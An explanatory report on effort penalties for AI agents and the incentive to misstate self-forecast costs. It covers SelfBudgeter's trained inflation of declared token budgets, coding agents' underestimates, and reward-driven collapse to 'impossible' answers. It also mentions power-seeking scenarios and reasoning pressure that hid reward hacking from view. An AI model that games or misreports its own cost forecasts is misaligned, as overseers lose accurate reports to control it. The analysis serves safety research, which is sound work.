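# Incentives for an AI agent to understate its own cost predictions when penalised on predicted effort

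## Why an AI might be penalised for the effort it expects to spend

An effort penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's score for the energy, computation, time or money that a plan takes. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that repairs software for its user. The agent ranks its plans by this score, or is rewarded according to it in training. Several writers on AI safety have suggested such penalties because a plan that takes over large amounts of computing power or electricity should require more effort than a modest plan for the same job, and so score worse.

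Before the agent acts, the penalty can only be based on a prediction of its effort. If the agent supplies that prediction, it can lower its penalty by predicting less effort without spending less.

### Why an agent might use too much

One reason to penalise an AI for the effort it expects to spend is that more resources help with almost any goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power seeking as a tendency to keep options open and acquire resources whatever the goal. It cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiding agents learned to lock movable blocks into barriers and the seeking agents learned to get over them with ramps, although controlling objects was not their main objective. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on agents that gather power as a means to other ends, gives the extreme case of a superintelligent theorem prover. It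 might turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, because any extra time or computing power makes it slightly more likely to settle the conjecture it is working on.

Small goals have the same problem. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), uses Disney's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick receives 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full and 0 otherwise. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty, so it keeps pouring because another bucket of water always raises the probability a little.

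Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point with an AI told to paint one car pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above one with a 0.999 chance, however much more work the first plan takes. The difference in expected value is only 0.0009, so any penalty on the additional work greater than 0.0009 reverses the order. This is the appeal of an effort penalty. A designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, but as Arbital points out, an enormously elaborate plan also meets that threshold, whereas the penalty ranks it below a simple one.

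### Proposals for a lazy AI

The idea has mostly circulated in informal writing. In *Laziness in AI*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Henage (2022) observed that people of ordinary intelligence do not usually try to take over the world, and attributed this to temperament, particularly a dislike of hard work. He suggested giving an AI "harsh utility penalties for doing hard work, especially hard work right now". In his example, half of the AI's utility at any moment depends on keeping its work below some threshold for the next hour. An AI that complies has secured 50 per cent of its total utility after one hour, 75 per cent after two and 87.5 per cent after three. Nearly all of the utility therefore depends on the first few hours, and less than a thousandth remains to be gained after ten. Henage did not say how to measure the work.

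Jon Garcia, commenting under the post, suggested measuring effort in joules. The AI could predict how much energy it would take to reach each goal it considers, and pass over a more satisfying goal if it needed far too much. An AI that values smiling faces might then choose to speak kindly to everybody rather than wire up everybody's facial muscles, because the wiring takes more energy. Garcia also suggested minimising the computation that goes into planning, because he thought people would find simpler plans easier to understand and react to. He thought this might be a useful tool but expected no guarantees from it.

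Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, had pointed Henage to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world. Garcia replied that laziness limits what the agent spends, though he thought the two were closely linked. They can still penalise the same plan differently. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AI that paints every car pink using self-replicating nanotechnology, which keeps replicating after the cars are painted. An impact penalty would count all of those copies, while an effort penalty might count only the work of making the first.

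In the same discussion, Garrett Baker liked the idea but listed three difficulties. Designers would still have to solve inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal that its training specifies. A lazy AI could not do anything very complex or clever. And a small chance that each action is harmful adds up over a long run of actions.

A separate forum question asked whether penalising an agent for the additional energy its actions consume, or the additional entropy they create, would be harder to get around than penalising it for how far the world has moved from its starting state. (Entropy is, roughly, physical disorder, and nearly every use of energy increases it.) One reply first objected, half-jokingly, that an AI under a strong enough entropy penalty might do nothing except rush to turn off the stars. To prevent that, the designers must compare the outcome with what would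 have happened had the AI done nothing, which involves choices that physics does not settle. The more serious objection was that many policies hardly increase entropy but still rearrange everything people care about.

The serious objection to penalising effort is that a harmful plan may require little of it. This seems right, and it applies to effort in general. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing him, and that wiping out humanity might likewise be the most efficient way to prevent opposition. Arbital describes an AI that builds a second, harder-working AI because that is the easy way to get the job done. An effort penalty needs accurate forecasts to do any good, but accuracy is not enough, because even a perfect forecast of effort would stop neither plan.

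*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, a forum post, is one of the few proposals to address how accurate the AI's predictions must be. The Strawberry Problem is how to get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cell without doing anything disruptive. The post proposes requiring the predicted change in local entropy production to stay within a fixed margin of what would occur if the AI did not act. According to the post, the AI need not compute this exactly, as long as its approximation is reasonably accurate. That is a large assumption when the approximation comes from the same system whose plans it limits.

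### Forecast and actual cost

A planner has to compare plans before carrying any of them out, so it must work with a forecast, the cost it predicts for each plan. The actual cost, meaning what carrying out a plan took, can only be measured afterwards, and only for the plan that was chosen. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers today mostly measure an agent's cost only after execution. That is good enough when a programming job runs a few dollars over budget, but it is too late to prevent an agent from taking over a data centre. During training, designers can wait for the actual cost and penalise the agent for that, but an agent choosing among new plans still has only forecasts to go on.

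The cost predictor is whatever produces the forecast. It may be part of the agent, or it may be the agent's world model, which predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. For example, *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict what an external tool, such as a stock-price service, would return if the agent called it. The agent can then simulate one likely sequence of calls and check its cost against a hard budget before paying for any of them. The simulated stock price may be wrong, but the format of the answer is usually right, and that is enough to show which tool the agent would call next.

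The cost predictor can also be a separate model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests, as a direction for future work, that other models could predict, before an agent starts a task, what kind of power it needs and how much, and that models could directly penalise an agent that seeks power. Such a predictor is frozen if designers keep its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) fixed while the agent trains or works.

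Effort also needs a unit. For a language model, a system that reads and writes text, the usual unit is the token, a word or part of a word, which roughly measures computation. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets budgets in steps, calls to outside tools or tokens, and its token budget counts everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Under the step budget, each turn counts as one unit, even though a turn in one of the test environments may contain several moves. The same behaviour can therefore appear to take little effort in one unit and a lot in another, even if nobody has made a false forecast.

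### The formula

With these terms the effort penalty is a single line:

score = value of the plan − λ × forecast

Here the designers choose λ (lambda), a positive number that sets how many points the agent loses for each unit of predicted effort. If λ is close to zero, the penalty is too small to deter extravagant plans. The agent does almost nothing when λ is very large, which is another form of the lazy AI that Baker complains about.

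Suppose a task is worth 12 points and actually takes 10 units of effort, and λ is 1. An honest forecast scores 12 − 10 = 2, while a forecast of 3 scores 12 − 3 = 9. The agent still uses 10 units, so the extra 7 points reflect no reduction in effort. It could have gained the same 7 points by finding a way to do the task with 3 units, as the designers hoped, but lowering the forecast is usually much easier.

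The false forecast also changes which plan the agent picks. Suppose a modest alternative is worth 5 points and takes 2 units of effort, for an honest score of 3. With honest forecasts, the agent picks the modest plan, because the high-effort plan scores only 2. With a forecast of 3 units for the high-effort plan, that plan scores 9 and the agent picks it instead. The order among the plans can change only if some forecasts are further below the true effort than others. If every forecast were 7 units too low, the order would stay the same, but some plans that should score below doing nothing would score above it. For example, a job worth 8 points that takes 10 units of effort would score 5 instead of −2.

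### Four sources of understatement

An understatement is a forecast below the expected actual cost, whatever the reason. "Expected" means averaged over the ways the plan might turn out, so a sound forecast is not an understatement just because bad luck makes the actual cost higher. A forecast of 3 for a plan that costs 10 could have at least four causes, and each needs its own remedy.

An honest error is an unintended mistake, such as when a coding agent does not realise how many files a bug affects. Agents make fewer of these errors when they have better information and more practice at forecasting.

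A search for the plan with the lowest predicted effort tends to find plans whose effort the predictor underestimates, even if the predictor's errors cancel out across all plans. Because of this selection effect, designers have to correct for the search as well as improve the predictor.

Bias learned in training comes from reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If low forecasts score higher, the agent will make more of them, whether or not it intends to deceive, until the designers change the scoring.

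Tampering means changing the cost predictor, its inputs or its training data to lower the forecast. The remedy is to remove the agent's access to them or its reason to tamper with them.

A low forecast from a penalised agent could be a response to the penalty or an ordinary error. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that every model tested had difficulty predicting its own token use, even though the experiment involved no effort penalty, so a low forecast alone is weak evidence that the penalty influenced it. Recording what the agent believes before the incentive can affect its report can help distinguish the two explanations. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for agents that report their confidence, fixing each agent's belief before collecting its report. A gap between belief and report suggests that the incentive affected the report, but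 the method would miss any bias that training had already introduced into the belief.

### Related research

No published work appears to address an agent that lowers its own forecast of effort because that forecast is penalised. An analysis has to draw on research about reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, and on studies of language models working to token budgets. It can also use scoring rules from research on forecasting, which score a forecaster on both the forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast earns the best expected score. The effort penalty depends only on the forecast and not on the effort actually spent, so it gives the agent no incentive to be honest.

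*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) contains the closest formal model. An agent chooses a hidden level of effort, which lowers its payoff but raises its chance of success, and then claims success or failure. If somebody verifies the outcome, the claim matches the truth. If nobody does, and success carries any bonus, the agent's best policy is to claim success every time. The same argument applies to forecasts. If nobody checks the forecast and λ is above zero, the best forecast is the lowest one the system will accept. In the example above, a forecast of zero would earn all 12 points. One difference helps the designers, who can measure the actual effort once the agent has carried out its plan and compare it with the forecast.

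*The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a related case, in which agents misreport their confidence to a user who decides whether to delegate a task to them. An agent that reports low confidence on an easy task gains only if the user regards a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which can happen only where strategic agents outnumber honest ones. The user's scepticism therefore limits this kind of misreporting. An effort penalty in its simplest form has no such check, because the formula subtracts whatever number the agent reports.

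## A language model trained to declare its own token budget

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to declare a token budget before it answers a mathematics question. The budget is the model's forecast of how many tokens its answer will use. Part of the reward depends on this budget, so the model can change its reward by declaring a different number and writing the same answer. For a correct answer, though, the reward usually favours a budget that is too high.

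The system is meant to shorten answers. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, often write far more than a question needs. One, QwQ-32B, gave 13 different solutions to the question "What is the answer to 2+3?" and used about 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary model. A declared budget also tells users how long an answer will take, and users can set their own budget if they want a shorter answer.

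### Two stages of training

Li and colleagues started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first stage, they fine-tuned it on 3,630 problems with worked answers. They set the budget for each problem to the number of tokens in its answer, so the model began by imitating accurate forecasts.

Imitation alone did not teach the model to predict its token use well. In one variant, the first stage of training used only hard problems with long solutions. After that stage, about 22 per cent of the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had lengths within 50 per cent of the declared budget. The figure was 23 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training had not yet included a penalty on the budget, so the misses were not a response to one.

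The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 problems. The model wrote five answers to each problem, each with its own budget, and the training algorithm made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Any bias this stage adds to the budgets is learned in training. The selection effect and tampering contribute little, since the model does not compare many plans and has no access to the scoring formula or the token count.

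### The reward, step by step

An answer that does not follow the required format scores −1. Otherwise the score depends on three things.

Correctness sets the band. A correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong answer earns between −0.5 and 0.

The position within the band depends on how the length of the answer compares with the budget. The designers choose a tolerance, α (alpha). If the length differs from the budget by more than the fraction α of the budget, the answer gets the bottom of its band. Within the tolerance it gets

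score = bottom of band + 0.5 × ½ × (1 + cos(π × |length − target| ÷ (2α × budget)))

which is highest when the length equals the target and falls smoothly to the bottom of the band at the far edge of the tolerance. The target for a correct answer is (1 − α) × budget, the shortest length within the tolerance, because the designers want correct answers to be brief. For a wrong answer it is (1 + α) × budget, the longest length allowed, because they hope that more working will lead to a correct one. This part of the reward ties the answer to the budget, and "the tying term" is a convenient name for it.

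Finally, the model loses 0.4 if its budget exceeds a ceiling. The ceiling is the number of tokens the original model used on the same question, if it answered correctly. If it answered wrongly, there is no ceiling, because a wrong answer doesn't show how many tokens the question needs. This is an effort penalty on the forecast, like the λ × forecast term in the basic formula, but the amount is fixed, so the model loses the same amount whether its budget is one token over the ceiling or ten times the ceiling.

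Li and colleagues chose the numbers so that a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one, whatever budget the model declares. A correct answer scores at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and a wrong one scores at most 0.

### What a false budget earns

Suppose the original model solved a problem in 2,000 tokens, which sets the ceiling, and the trained model now writes a 1,000-token answer. With α at 0.5, the trained model's score depends on the budget it declared, as follows.

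| Declared budget | Score if the answer is correct | Score if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 667 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 700 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 (honest) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 | −0.47 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 2,001 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

An honest declaration of a correct answer earns 0.75. Declaring 2,000 instead raises the score by a quarter of a point for the same answer, while declaring 700 lowers it by almost as much. The score drops sharply just above 2,000 because the penalty of 0.4 applies and the answer also becomes too short for the tolerance. If the ceiling were 1,900, a budget just over it would still be within the tolerance and would score about 0.60.

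The model overstates its budget because the tying term depends only on the ratio of length to budget. The designers intended a model that declares 1,000 tokens to try to finish in 500, but it can get the same ratio and the same full score much more easily by declaring 2,000 and writing 1,000. A model that declares 200 tokens and answers correctly in 100 also scores 1.00, so below the ceiling the formula doesn't reward shorter answers.

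Near the ceiling, a model can still score higher by understating its budget. If a correct answer takes 2,200 tokens, an honest budget scores 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, while a budget of 2,000 scores 0.67. For a much longer answer, overstating can score higher. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores at most 0.50 with any budget under the ceiling, but 0.60 with a declared budget of 6,000, even after the penalty for exceeding the ceiling. This is because the penalty is no larger for a budget far over the ceiling than for one slightly over it.

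Wrong answers reverse the incentive. When a wrong answer takes 1,000 tokens, the best budget to declare is about 667, a third less than it uses. The designers wanted the model to think for longer when it was wrong, but it can satisfy the formula by declaring a smaller budget instead.

The model has to declare its budget before it knows whether the answer will be right. Say that it has a probability p of being right, and that the answer will take 1,000 tokens either way. For budgets from 667 to 2,000, the expected score is then

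expected score = p − 0.25 + 0.25 × (2p − 1) × s

where s depends on the budget. It is −1 at 667, 0 at the honest 1,000 and 1 at 2,000. If p is above one half, the model does best to declare twice what it needs, and if p is below one half it does best to declare two thirds of what it needs. An honest budget is never strictly the best choice. At even odds all of these budgets score the same, but in every other case some false budget scores higher. The trained model solves 84 per cent of GSM8K problems and 21 per cent of those in AIME 2025, a difficult competition for school students, so the same formula would encourage overstatement on the easy set and understatement on the hard one, as long as the model can tell roughly how hard a question is.

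### What happened when the tolerance changed

Li and colleagues observed this overstatement during training. With α fixed at 0.5, the model first learned to match its budget to the length of its answers. Later it began to inflate the budget, so that its answers fell near the short end of the tolerance, where the score is highest. They call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The result matches the prediction from the worked example and is good evidence that training can bias a forecast when the reward depends on that forecast.

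A tight fixed tolerance had the opposite result, and the budget quickly collapsed to the length of the answer. This made the forecasts accurate, but Li and colleagues counted it as a failure because it kept the model from learning how much to write. With α fixed at 0.2, the average answer to AIME 2025 shrank from 14,444 tokens to 1,546, and the share of correct answers fell from 22 to 10 per cent.

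That result also shows that a language model, unlike many other agents, can make a low token forecast come true by stopping early, though its accuracy falls. A robot that forecasts three units of energy for a job that needs ten, for example, will either use ten or leave the job unfinished.

The eventual solution was to start with a very loose tolerance and tighten it during training, with α falling linearly from 6.0 to 0.1. The formula suggests why this works, even though an α of 0.5 was already loose enough to cause inflation. An honest budget for a correct answer scores 0.75 whatever α is, so the incentive to inflate depends on how much more an inflated budget scores. In the example above, doubling the budget to 2,000 raises the score to 1.00 when α is 0.5 but only to 0.78 when α is 6.0. On this schedule α stays above 1 for about 85 per cent of training and is below 0.5 only for the last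 7 per cent, so the model spends little time at the settings where doubling raises the score most.

Even at the end, when α is 0.1, the model earns the most by overstating its budget. For a correct answer of 1,000 tokens, the best budget is about 1,111, which earns the full 1.00. A budget of 2,000 is now far outside the tolerance and earns 0.50. Tightening α therefore limits the bias to about 11 per cent without removing it. The designers could remove it by setting the target equal to the budget. An exact forecast would then score highest, but there would be no pressure on the model to give shorter answers.

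Li and colleagues measured how closely answers matched their declared budgets after training, using a variant with α fixed at 0.2 and a first stage based on GSM8K. Answer length was within 50 per cent of the declared budget in 98 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 96 per cent on MATH, and within 20 per cent in roughly 65 per cent of cases. When they fitted a straight line to the GSM8K results, each extra token in the budget went with 0.79 extra tokens in the answer, very close to the ratio of 0.8 that the formula favours for correct answers when α is 0.2. This only hints that the model overstates its budgets, because the fitted line need not pass through zero and the corresponding figure on MATH was 1.03.

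The improvement over the first stage is large, but part of it may not come from better forecasting. The model could also have learned to write answers that fit the budget it declared, and the match between budget and length would look the same either way.

### Accuracy, length and the parts of the reward

The full method made answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Averaged over three sets of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 61 per cent fewer tokens than the original. A 7-billion-parameter version used 48 per cent fewer and was slightly more accurate than its original on all three. Li and colleagues also trained the smaller model with parts of the reward missing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average length in tokens. Every trained version also received a reward for following the format. MATH500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems.

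| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.1%, 2,865 | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
| Correctness | 84.6%, 1,258 | 76.3%, 3,123 | 20.0%, 11,095 |
| Correctness and tying term | 82.9%, 2,151 | 78.0%, 3,109 | 15.6%, 4,672 |
| Correctness and ceiling penalty | 84.3%, 1,263 | 76.7%, 2,983 | 21.1%, 7,263 |
| All parts | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |

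AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the results average three runs, so the gap between 22.2 and 21.1 per cent is one answer out of 90.

The headline figure overstates the budget's effect on easy problems. On GSM8K, a reward for correctness alone already reduces the average to 1,258 tokens, and adding the two budget terms reduces it by only another 2 per cent. Adding them reduces the average by 25 per cent on MATH500 and 61 per cent on AIME 2025.

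Most of the shortening seems harmless. Li and colleagues looked at 381 GSM8K problems that both the original and the trained model solved, and on which the trained model's answer was less than 70 per cent as long as the original's. In 96 per cent of them, the trained model only dropped filler such as "Hmm, okay" and "Let me check". In the rest, it found a more efficient solution. On another 20 problems, the original model was right but the trained model's much shorter answer was wrong because it left out an important step.

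### If nothing tied the answer to the budget

Without the tying term, the formula comes close to a bare effort penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the model still loses 0.4 for a budget over the ceiling. In the example with a ceiling of 2,000, a correct answer earns 1 whether the model declares 1, 700 or 2,000 tokens, so the model has no reason to forecast accurately. If the answer takes 5,000 tokens, an honest budget earns 0.6 and any budget up to 2,000 earns 1. The prompt does not include the ceiling, so the safest declaration is a very low number, which is certain to be under it.

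The version trained with correctness and the ceiling penalty comes closest to testing this. On GSM8K its answers averaged 1,263 tokens, against 1,258 for the version with no penalty, so penalising the declared budget did not reduce actual effort there. On AIME 2025, however, the answers were about a third shorter. Possibly the first stage of training had taught the model to write less after a smaller budget, so some answers shrank when the penalty lowered the budgets. The results table omits the declared budgets, so it does not show whether the model declared low budgets on GSM8K and ignored them, or hardly changed its budgets.

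Some evidence suggests that if the budget fell, answers would get shorter, but by less than the budget. Li and colleagues gave a trained variant fixed budgets from 50 to 2,000 tokens and found that average answer length rose linearly with the budget. The line started higher for harder problems, so a budget close to zero would not have brought the length of those answers close to zero.

The tying term can also fail if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the fixed 0.4 is replaced with a penalty on every token in the budget, as in the basic effort penalty, and α stays at 0.5. At 0.2 points per thousand tokens, an honest budget for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The best declaration is about 1,450, which scores 0.67, so the model still overstates. At 0.5 points per thousand, the honest budget scores 0.25. A budget of one token scores 0.50, because the tying term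 cannot push a correct answer below the bottom of its band, and no other budget scores higher. The direction of the bias depends on the size of the per-token penalty as well as on the shape of the formula. Raising the penalty to discourage extravagant plans may therefore cause a model that overstated its budget to understate it.

Google found a similar weakness in penalties on written reasoning. Training pressure on a model's written reasoning cut the model's mentions of reward hacking by 61 per cent, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

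### Budgets set from outside

Designers can remove the incentive to understate by setting the budget themselves and measuring the length of the answer. The model then makes no forecast, so it can raise its score only by changing what it writes.

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the budget in the prompt and inserts a marker into the model's working each time it has used another eighth of its allowance. Measured length determines up to 0.15 of a maximum score of 1. An answer that exactly fills the budget earns all of this, and one that overruns by a quarter earns none, because the formula counts overruns 16 times as heavily as shortfalls. The training budget fell in steps from 6,000 tokens to 2,000. On MATH500, the share of answers that finished within 2,000 tokens rose from 47 per cent after the first step to 87 per cent after the last. However, an answer that uses half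 of its budget earns only three quarters of the length reward, so a model that could finish early has a small incentive to keep writing.

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets an average token budget for all questions and penalises each answer by λ times the fraction by which it exceeds that budget. The method does not penalise answers within the budget, nor does it reward padding. During training, it raises λ when the average answer exceeds the budget and lowers it when the average is within the budget. An earlier form of the penalty counted every token, even below the budget, and the model's answers became extremely short. So a penalty on measured effort can also be too strong, but the damage is visible in the answers. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52 per cent fewer tokens on four mathematics tests, and its average accuracy fell from 51.1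 to 50.3 per cent.

A single budget suits some questions better than others. *HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a budget for each question by having the model answer it ten times and taking the median length of the correct answers. Only correct answers shorter than the budget receive a reward, and the shortest receive the most. Because the budget depends on the model's own answers, the model could raise it by writing longer correct ones. But training compares the ten answers with each other, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. On models of 9 to 122 billion parameters, the method reduced token use by 19 to 46 per cent, and average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

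All three methods measure token use after the model has written its answer. They can train a model to use fewer tokens, but they do not give the user an estimate for each question to read before deciding whether to wait. Li and colleagues wanted the declared budget partly for this purpose.

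## Coding agents asked to forecast their own costs

The SelfBudgeter reward gave a language model an incentive to declare a false budget. To judge how much such an incentive lowers forecasts, designers need to know what agents forecast without it. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which forecast their token use poorly and usually underestimate it, even without an effort penalty.

### Forecasts before the work starts

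In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues tested eight language models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. Each problem comes with tests that check the repair. The models worked inside OpenHands, a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. Each model attempted every task four times, and the actual cost was the average over the four runs.

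In separate sessions, the same agents forecast how many tokens each task would take. An agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but it was instructed to finish with an estimate instead of a repair. It had to divide the job into stages, such as reading, debugging and checking, and forecast input tokens (what the model reads) separately from output tokens (what it writes). The instructions included one worked example, with a final forecast of about 1.27 million tokens. Each model made three forecasts for every task, and nothing in the set-up rewarded a low forecast.

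The correlation between forecast and actual token use was at most 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.39 for output tokens, which means its forecasts accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in actual use. The highest correlation for input tokens was 0.38, by Kimi K2. The other models predicted input less well than output.

Each of the eight models understated its costs in most of its forecasts. The gap between forecast and actual use was widest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range even as actual use rose into the millions.

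The worked example might have caused the underestimates by suggesting too low a number, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Their forecasts were even further below the actual cost, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had made the forecasts better. The result also shows that a forecast depends partly on the prompt, which complicates using it to set a penalty.

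Forecasting also takes effort. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 per cent of a task's cost on predicting that cost, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 32 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task, without forecasting better than the others. An effort penalty that covers only the plan would leave this spending out. An agent could also avoid the penalty on much of its reading by doing it while preparing the forecast.

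### Why the cost is hard to foresee

Input tokens dominate because an agent reads its whole history again at each step. It reads the task and acts, then reads the task, its action and the result before acting again. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, compares this to a snowball. If the agent starts with L tokens of context, adds g tokens at each step and takes n steps, then

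input tokens = n × L + g × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose L is 5,000 and g is 1,000. Twenty steps take 290,000 input tokens, and forty steps take 980,000. An agent that expects twenty steps and needs forty has predicted half the steps but less than a third of the input tokens.

These numbers are realistic. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, recorded GPT-5.4 on 144 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The median run made about 20 model calls and used between 245,000 and 315,000 tokens, depending on the software around the model. Input made up 99 per cent of the tokens. They also derive a more general version of the formula, in which text added to the context during one stretch of work is counted again in full at every later call.

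The formula gives one reason why forecasts may be biased low. Suppose the agent in the example is equally likely to need 10 steps or 30. Its forecast of 20 steps is right on average, but its average cost is 340,000 tokens, not the 290,000 that a 20-step run uses, because the 30-step run adds more tokens than the 10-step run saves. An agent that calculates its cost from the average number of steps will therefore understate its expected cost, even if its step forecast is unbiased.

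When Bai and colleagues broke down the bills of Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading was the largest item in every phase of the work, even though providers charge much less for text that a model has read before.

Actual costs also vary between runs of the same task. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the difference was thirtyfold. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Agents also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more on the failed tasks, and GPT-5 used fewer than half a million more. To forecast these costs, an agent would have to predict that it will repeat its own work or fail to notice that it is stuck.

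Experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer also agreed only modestly with the agents' token use. Almost 7 per cent of the tasks that experts put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour.

Variation in token use would by itself make forecasts miss in both directions, but it can produce understatement if a few runs use far more tokens than the rest. Suppose a task usually takes 1 million tokens but takes 11 million one time in ten. The average is 2 million, so an agent that forecasts 1 million is usually right but understates its expected token use by half. An effort penalty is most needed for the rare large runs, which this forecast misses.

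### Forecasts during the work

An agent might forecast better after it has done part of the job. Lin and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN* with five models and four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several web-style searches, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business with budgets for money, time and storage space. They recorded each agent working without a budget, then replayed the run to the same model, stopping after each turn to ask how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper limit, or say that it could no longer finish within the budget.

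The models' intervals were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B were the most optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to erring equally in both directions. On SWE-bench, the share of intervals that contained the true remaining cost ranged from 6.5 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 44.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 Instant. Being good at a task did not make a model much better at predicting its cost.

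Re-reading cannot explain the understatement in these results, because Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens at each turn and the warehouse budgets did not involve tokens at all. A few runs with very high usage cannot explain all of it either, because a forecast of the typical run would be too high about as often as too low.

Overconfidence about success probably explains some of the bias. The agents were asked how much they needed to finish the job, and an agent that is going to fail may give an estimate that would be sensible if the job were going well. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60 per cent of the budget still said more than 70 per cent of the time that they could finish. They mostly recognised failure in the last fifth of the run.

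The forecasts were still useful for deciding when to stop. Ending each run the first time the model declared it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This use only requires the model to recognise a hopeless run, whereas an effort penalty depends on the numerical forecast.

### Training a model to forecast

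Lin and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters to forecast how many more tokens it would use in a small version of Sokoban. They used supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers, followed in some versions by reinforcement learning. The correct answers were intervals around the true token count, and the researchers varied the width of these intervals. In the table, coverage is the share of the model's intervals that contained the true count, and error is the median distance from the interval's midpoint to the true count, as a percentage of that count.

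| Training | Correct on whether it could finish | Coverage | Error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 10.5% | 65.5% | 0.021 |
| Supervised, ±30% | 91.1% | 37.4% | 53.9% | 0.210 |
| Supervised, ±30%, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 46.8% | 28.2% | 0.264 |
| Supervised, ±100 tokens | 90.0% | 46.8% | 49.1% | 0.105 |
| Supervised, ±1,000 tokens | 90.0% | 89.5% | 169.5% | 0.087 |
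| Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 0% | none given | 0.100 |

The more meaningful gain from reinforcement learning is the fall in error from 54 to 28 per cent. Coverage also rose from 10.5 to 47 per cent, but supervised training alone reached the same coverage with intervals of 100 tokens on either side, and wider intervals can cover almost any cost without predicting it precisely.

Reinforcement learning failed without supervised training first. In one run, the model learned to label every task impossible. In another, it learned to give single numbers instead of intervals. Those forecasts earned no reward, so its only reward came from the cases it correctly labelled impossible.

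The reward formula explains the first failure. A correct declaration that a task was impossible earned 0.2. For a task that the agent could finish, an interval that contained the true cost earned

reward = 1.8 × (1 − width of interval ÷ true cost)

with a minimum of zero, and an interval that missed earned nothing. Half of the tasks were impossible, so a model that always answered "impossible" earned 0.10 on average. A model that always gave an interval could earn at most 0.9 times its coverage. At the untrained model's coverage of 10.5 per cent, that is less than 0.10 even if every interval had no width at all. Giving up on forecasting therefore paid better than forecasting, until supervised training had made the intervals good enough to compete.

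Lin and colleagues wrote a reward for accurate forecasts, but a model trained on it learned to stop forecasting. The reward also favoured narrow intervals over reliable ones. The version with the highest average reward, 0.289, had a coverage of only 28 per cent. This experiment is the closest of these to an effort penalty, because the reward changed the forecast while the cost of the recorded run stayed the same. It does not show a model learning to understate its costs, which this reward gave it no particular reason to do.

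After training, coverage reached 57 per cent on the search questions and 78.5 per cent for money in the warehouse task, but it was zero on SWE-bench, where only about half of the model's answers were in the right format. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a different kind of task, the models received between 17 and 36 per cent of the reward they had received on the original one. A designer could not rely on puzzles to train coding agents out of understating their costs.

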